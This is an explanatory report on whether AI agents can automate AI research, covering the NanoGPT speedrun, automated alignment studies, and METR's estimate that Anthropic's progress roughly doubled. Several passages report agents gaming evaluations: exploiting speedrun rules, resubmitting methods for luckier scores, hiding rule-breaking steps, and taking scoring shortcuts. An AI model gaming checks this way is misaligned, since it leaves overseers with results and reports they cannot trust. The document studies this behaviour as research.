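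Lee points out that goals may shift as people work on a project, and that colleagues can disagree about whether a finished task was done well. An architect might spend two years on a building while the budget shrinks and the planning office objects. Even if an agent passes a 16-hour test with fixed instructions, we learn little about how it would cope with that.

### Which work, and in which sense?

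AI's clearest advantage over people is speed. When AI agents complete a self-contained programming task, they are typically several times faster than skilled professionals, partly because they can often write the code in one go and look fewer things up.

Although AI prices are falling, agents and people are still fairly close in cost. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost about $2,400 at the company's public prices. Agents were doing about 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent time cost roughly $50, comparable to a professional's pay. An agent does more in an hour than a person when it succeeds, but the $50 figure includes failed attempts and excludes the time people spend checking the work. Agents are therefore cheaper mainly where they usually succeed or where their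 work is quick to check.

How the quality of AI's work compares with people's depends on how much of the job the test includes. By the end of 2025, experts rated AI models' versions of many short, well-specified documents at least as good as a professional's. People remain better at work that depends heavily on judgement, and probably at most large projects with many connected parts. None of these tests measures how much work software does in total.

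AI's greatest advantage over people is how fast it improves, since no profession doubles the length of the tasks its members can handle every few months. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary interface, although the task lengths, or horizons, differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a field where the horizon is a hundredth as long would be a little over two years behind.

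## How much research can AI do without people?

The feedback argument depends above all on the research that makes AI better. Software can be much better at some steps of research than at others. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns faster if its training text goes from easy to difficult.

| Step | In this project | A sign that it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Does the order of the text matter? | Other people use the answer, perhaps years later |
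| Design a test | Train two small models on the same text, one sorted and one shuffled | Experts accept the comparison as fair |
| Write the code | A program that rates each text and sorts them | It runs and passes its tests |
| Run it | Start the training on rented chips and restart it after crashes | The training finishes |
| Judge the result | The sorted model is 2% ahead, which may be luck | The gap survives a repeat |
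| Decide what comes next | Try a larger model, sort differently or give up | Hard to tell, since nobody tries the other options |

A program can check most of the coding and running within minutes. Choosing a question and deciding what comes next take expert judgement, and it may be years before anyone knows whether that judgement was good. AI has improved most at work that a program can check, so we expect it to be strongest in the middle of the table and weaker at the two ends.

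### What the laboratories report

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" (Fortune, 2026). The tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still choose the research questions, but OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would choose its own.

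OpenAI judged by its own metrics that it had met the goal. It also published a figure of 3.1 agent workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks the figure is slightly too low because its records miss some of Claude's work. But the figure measures lines of code, so it can overstate Claude's share of the work. If an engineer spends a morning deciding how a program should handle damaged files and Claude then writes all 2,000 lines of it, Claude's share of the lines is 100%.

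Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a programming session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and the rate can also shift when staff change what they ask for.

Anthropic tests how well its models run experiments towards a fixed goal by giving each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code faster. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.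 The results are better evidence that Claude improved a great deal at this sort of task in a year.

Anthropic's evidence on how well AI decides what to do next in research is weaker. It searched real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

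Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were bad, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%, of all decisions. We don't know the real share of bad decisions. Even at 24%, a researcher might gain from asking the model for a second opinion, if they can recognise when its suggestion is better.

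### The speedrun

Anthropic's speed test starts from code with plenty of room for improvement, whereas dozens of volunteers have already spent two years speeding up the code in the NanoGPT speedrun. They compete to train a small language model, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of the volunteers' ideas have spread beyond the competition, including Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights that is now used to train models thousands of times larger.

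METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare how much progress people and agents make for the same money. It calls the budget at which they make equal progress the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records, which took 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. These estimates tended to be too low. For one small patch, the model estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor had spent 40 on reading and experiments. Scaling the estimates up to match the interviews gives about 16 hours for each 1%, which costs roughly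 $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, as agents working alone. Each had five days, 32 H100s for its experiments, and a budget of $10,000 to cover both the model and the chips. They started from record 78, set in March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train. METR had tried starting from a much older record, but the models seemed to have memorised later ones. One wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements".

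GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final code. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table gives the results for the two best.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that held up | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the gain fit to merge | About 60% | About 50% |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
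| Horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human labour would buy a gain of about 4%, compared with 1.5% from the best agent. The horizons depend heavily on that estimate, which is probably too low because it leaves out the contributors' spending on chips and about 500 hours that one of them spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. A higher estimate would make the agents look better by comparison.

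The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and decided which were fit to merge. The best change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by timing the steps of training. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", of little use for training other models. Some changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

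The agents spent 70% to 90% of most budgets on experiments, many of which were probably unnecessary. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would cut the cost considerably but wouldn't raise the largest gain much. Record 78 included some improvements made by AI, so agents may already have made the easiest gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could do better.

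### Why a second run adds so little

Even if $3,300 spent on an agent buys as much as $3,300 spent on a person, a laboratory that spends ten times as much on agents won't get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, where they compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person picks slowly but can reach all of them, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. Adding a second agent of the same height doesn't bring any higher apples within reach.

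In the model, the share of apples still on the tree is:

Share left = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the agent can reach 30 of them. With spending measured in thousands of dollars, let h be 0.05 and a be 0.5, so the agent finds improvements within its reach ten times as fast per dollar. The table shows how many improvements each budget yields.

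| Budget | People alone | Agents alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| $5,000 | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| $10,000 | 39 | 30 | 46 |
| $20,000 | 63 | 30 | 67 |

People overtake the agents at about $6,900, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. Doubling the agents' budget from $10,000 to $20,000 gains almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first $2,700 on agents and everything after that on people. With a $10,000 budget, this plan yields 46 improvements, seven more than people would find alone.

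A better model lets the agent make more of the improvements. If the next release can reach 50 of the 100 improvements instead of 30, the agent makes the 20 new ones quickly and then stalls again. Each release therefore brings a burst of progress, whereas many economic models assume that AI speeds up research permanently. Cunningham and Shetty expect the bursts to blur together in practice, partly because companies release models so often. Human discoveries can also create new easy improvements for agents.

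Experience outside METR's tests fits this picture fairly well. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve a program that trains a small language model. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these made training about 11% faster. Karpathy said he hadn't found these improvements himself, but that they weren't groundbreaking research.

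In METR's runs, however, the newer agents didn't hit a fixed limit like the one in the model. Each doubling of their budget, up to several thousand dollars, brought a roughly equal gain. Returns still shrink quickly. If going from $1,000 to $2,000 gains half a per cent, the next half a per cent costs another $2,000 and the one after that another $4,000. The model also leaves out teams of people and agents, which may achieve more than either alone.

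### When a program can check the answer

Mathematics is an unusually good field for automated research because a program can check whether a proof is correct. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. If an agent produced plausible proofs for 600 open problems and only 12 were right, mathematicians reading one proof a day would need more than two years of working days to check them all. If the proofs were formal, the proof assistant would reject the 588 wrong ones and take up almost none of the mathematicians' time, so even an agent that is usually wrong could be useful.

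People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. An agent might correctly prove a theorem that somebody translated carelessly, and the proof assistant would still accept the proof. The proof assistant also can't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and that some six hundred remained. Cunningham and Shetty quoted his remarks in April 2026. He compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, and had therefore reached the tops of the lowest walls. He expected the next big advance in models to solve a few more problems.

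He also said that the tools he was discussing either solved a problem or failed, and were "really bad at creating partial progress". A count of solved problems doesn't show this weakness. A mathematician who fails to prove a theorem may still prove a special case or show why an obvious approach can't work, and the next person can start from there. A proof assistant can check the special case, but someone first has to see that it is a useful step.

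### Alignment research with a score

AI experiments have no equivalent of a proof assistant, but researchers can choose a score in advance and let agents try to raise it. Two studies from Anthropic and its fellows programme did this for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each result on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a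 combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. But when the researchers tested another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics test, for example, one scored well by choosing the most common answer to each question, which was often right, without solving the problem the researchers cared about.

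Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then took on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then picks a method.
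2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so it can't change its reasons afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude checks the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and checks that its general abilities haven't suffered.

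For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked to improve results on only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

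The comparison gives the agents a large advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. The scoring was also harsh on untested ideas, because a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen their method fail would presumably have changed it and tried again.

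In 30 further runs of the study, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own. People may therefore contribute little by suggesting methods for problems that have good benchmarks. In this study, though, people had already chosen the ten behaviours, and had found and validated benchmarks that measure them.

The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Monitoring can catch such cheating when the rules are precise. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), many important tasks in alignment research have no clear measure of success and are hard for people to supervise. Automated research on those tasks could look convincing while containing serious errors that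 neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive.

### Whole projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on research without a fixed score. It used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other is about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model usually receives. An agent received each paper's main research question but had no access to the paper or its findings.

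The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further money for chips. They could search the web, hand work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. An author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did well in the middle of the research process. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair only one technical fault, in the scaffold, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled what the original researchers had tried early on.

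The agents' problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested six approaches, mostly on real data with artificial changes, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the goal was unattainable. Its human reviewer called this conclusion a "huge leap".

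In about fifteen rounds of review, the two agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Anthropic's study measured something different, so its 64% doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. In Anthropic's test, a model has to suggest one good next step just after the researcher has made a poor choice. Kirgis's agents chose hundreds of steps in a row. Many of those steps were sensible in isolation, but the agents lacked the judgement to see that the whole project was failing and needed a different approach.

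Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To test whether the scaffold had caused the mistakes, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own programming agent. It made many of the same mistakes, but this time it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly.

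The AI reviewers found many of the right faults, so the agents may not need better reviews. A company could perhaps train agents to respond to such reviews, using the reviewer's verdict as the reward. That would work only if the reviewer can tell good papers from bad. This study doesn't show whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

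Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind. Anthropic argues that most of it doesn't, because ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

The speedrun partly supports Anthropic's view. From January 2025 to April 2026, contributors cut training time by 57% through many small changes, none of which contributed more than 8%. But METR believes most of these changes were original. It roughly estimates that an original change took about eight times as much human effort per 1% improvement as a borrowed one. Cunningham and Shetty found that only four of the first 77 records credited help from AI systems.

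## Is AI already making AI development faster?

AI can speed up AI development by helping researchers, long before it can carry out a whole research project itself. It has probably already done so at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but both estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before METR published them.

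### Why a faster pace is hard to explain

Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on a test for two years, then 20 points in the third. That year, the laboratory's researchers start using AI agents, but the laboratory also hires more people, buys more chips, finds better training data and adopts a new training method. Any of these changes could account for part of the extra 10 points, and because they all happened at once, it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

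Growth in an input such as training compute can explain the extra points only if the input grew faster than before. If the laboratory tripled its compute every year, compute probably added about as many points in the first year as in the third, since scores tend to rise by a similar amount with each tripling. The same reasoning applies to staff and data.

A new method can speed up progress even if AI does hardly any of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capability began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more training by reward. Claude wrote at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time, so AI assistance is unlikely to explain the speedup.

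The way progress is measured can also produce an acceleration. Benjamin Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic made up a growing share of it, which would have happened even if neither company's growth rate had changed. A chart of the best AI models can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

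### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so it can keep tracking progress after models have outgrown any one of them. Epoch AI starts with a table of which model scored what on which benchmark, and estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The basic formula is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

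Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 30 points above it about 95%. The capabilities of two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

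The scores are estimates. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The trend also depends on which models the analyst includes, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four versions of the data. One version keeps only models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

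Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which can include models it hasn't released. Todd thinks it probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. In spring 2026 he noted that Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend on the ECI, according to outside analysts, but looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months on the AECI. A commenter on his post replied that both readings used the same data points from Anthropic. If so, people disagreed about whether the same scores showed progress continuing at its usual pace or nearly tripling in speed.

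### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

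In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints METR's summary of what it could examine. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, figures for training compute and headcount, records of code changes, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. In a few cases, it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The scores for unreleased models mattered most for the headline result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October 2026, so anyone relying on public models would have missed the most recent progress.

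METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models became twice as capable, and one increase in pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval around 1.9, which covers only the noise in one way of fitting the scores. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, most of the METR staff on the project reached this judgement, though they disagreed among themselves and remained very unsure.

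According to the same text, METR considers a large acceleration surprising because improvements get harder to find and much of AI progress has come from scaling up compute. Other inputs would therefore have to grow a great deal to double the overall pace. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

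### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that compute didn't grow fast enough after October 2025 to explain why progress sped up. Compute may still have contributed to progress.

The finding covers only training compute, not the inference compute that runs Anthropic's agents. The progress METR attributes to AI is therefore partly due to the amount of computing power Anthropic can devote to those agents. A university with the same model and far fewer chips might gain much less.

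METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would have risen only to about 1.2. But both the 80% and the total acceleration are uncertain. If AI's share is 80%, AI added 24% to the old rate if progress is now 1.3 times as fast, and 160% if it is three times as fast.

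METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew over the following year. Anthropic may have made a sudden but ordinary gain, such as a better training method, and AI assistance may then have become useful enough to keep the pace high. The published evidence doesn't settle whether this happened.

Most of the help came from people using AI as an assistant. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training by itself, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR is describing what Jack Clark calls the prosaic version of recursive self-improvement, in which people still run the laboratory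 and get more done. Whether such a gain can sustain itself depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

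Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

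His agreement gives METR some support, since he has seen the data, but he isn't neutral. A company may want to be known for fast progress if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, or for slower progress if its chief executive has just called for a slower pace.

thezvi suspects that the published argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but we can't assume that the missing evidence all pointed the same way. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

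### How the estimate could be wrong

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration factor ranges from 1.1, which would mean little acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 look exaggerated. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would be a reason to take Anthropic's own scores more seriously than the mixed ones.

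Measuring from an unusually slow period would exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose that Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025, although 14 would have been normal for a company with its resources, and have risen by 19 a year since. Its scores would then be rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as normal. METR lists unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

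The AECI also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could rise quickly while progress on messier work stayed closer to its old pace. For example, a laboratory could double its rate of progress on programming puzzles but gain much less in choosing research questions.

The estimate may also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and occasions when the AECI grew more slowly than AI's real-world effects. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it isn't confident about this.

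METR's report covers only one company, Anthropic. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Indian Express, but doesn't say how fast that progress is. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, we would expect a similar one at other companies with comparable models and plenty of chips. Finding none would suggest that something particular to Anthropic was responsible.

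### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to 1.9

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

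The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so "about two" would have been a fairer summary than "less than two". METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

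Anthropic then published estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The table compares them with METR's figures.

| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Gives a lower limit |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest internal models |
| METR, using the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Adds the newest internal models |
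| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Shows how much the method matters |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | Mixes companies that may tune to benchmarks differently |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Covers well-specified tasks only |

The first three rows don't show a steady climb, because the first is only a lower limit and the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding new data to the same kind of calculation.

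Ramez Naam, who compared METR's time horizons with office data, argued in September 2026 that AI was still improving at a steady rate. His evidence included agents' roughly flat success rate on OpenAI's real research tasks, but workplace success rates are a poor guide to progress. His case is stronger if only released models are counted. As thezvi concedes, one can then argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. That is much harder to argue when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

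The disagreement should become easier to settle as those models, or their successors, are released and Epoch AI and others can test them independently. If Anthropic's internal scores are reliable, the new models should score clearly above the trend of earlier public models. If they fall on that trend, Naam's case will look much stronger and the AECI much less reliable.

### Twelve times as productive?

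Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to the Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these estimates were right, we might expect the company to be moving far more than twice as fast.

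Infobae reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little effort. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. The best-known demonstration is METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, compares that result with the rapid gains on benchmarks and asks what each measurement rewards.

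The 19% figure is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The trial had also become hard to repeat, because many developers no longer wanted to do part of their work without AI and withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. Leaving out those tasks makes a trial underestimate the benefit of AI. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

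People raised the same doubts about Anthropic's earlier surveys. In one system card, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean gain of over threefold. The forum user wunan, in *wunan's Shortform*, didn't believe these figures and pointed to METR's trial. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised that survey.

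Even if the answer of "12 times" is accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.54, of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher who would never have spent three hours on an interactive chart may ask for one when it takes 15 minutes. The chart is made 12 times faster, but it may be worth very little. To measure value separately from speed, METR (2026) designed a survey that asks people in three ways how much more value they produce because of AI. It also asks how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools.

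### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

In July 2026 METR (2026) worked out how much faster research might go if the eightfold figure were accurate. The simplest version of the calculation, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, is:

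Gain in a researcher's output = M^β

The gain is M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increased and β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The other half of the work, such as reading results and planning experiments, limits the total gain.

METR also varied how easily coding and other work can replace each other, and the gain barely changed, ranging from 2.75 to 2.91. It fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 when METR assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. On these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code would still more than double what a researcher gets done.

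The result is much more sensitive to how the eightfold increase in code is measured. AI-written code may take more lines to do the same thing. If it takes twice as many, M is 4 rather than 8, and the gain is 2. METR adds that some of the new code is barely useful, which would reduce M further. The gain also depends on how much of the day a researcher used to spend coding. If it was a quarter, an eightfold increase in code gives a gain of only about 1.7.

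These gains are for individuals, and a laboratory's progress depends on more than how much each person produces. Ten researchers who each prepare experiments twice as fast may have to wait for the same chips. The company still benefits if they use the wait to choose their experiments more carefully, but its models won't necessarily improve twice as fast. METR's calculation therefore makes it plausible that Anthropic's pace doubled, but doesn't show that it did. The models' scores are stronger evidence for the doubling.

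## When would AI research speed itself up without further help?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but we can't tell from this whether the pace will keep rising. Anthropic was also using more and more computing power over that time, and progress might slow again if it stopped adding chips. To see whether acceleration could continue without more chips, economists write an equation for how research produces progress, then assume that AI does some of the research.

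### Jones's equation

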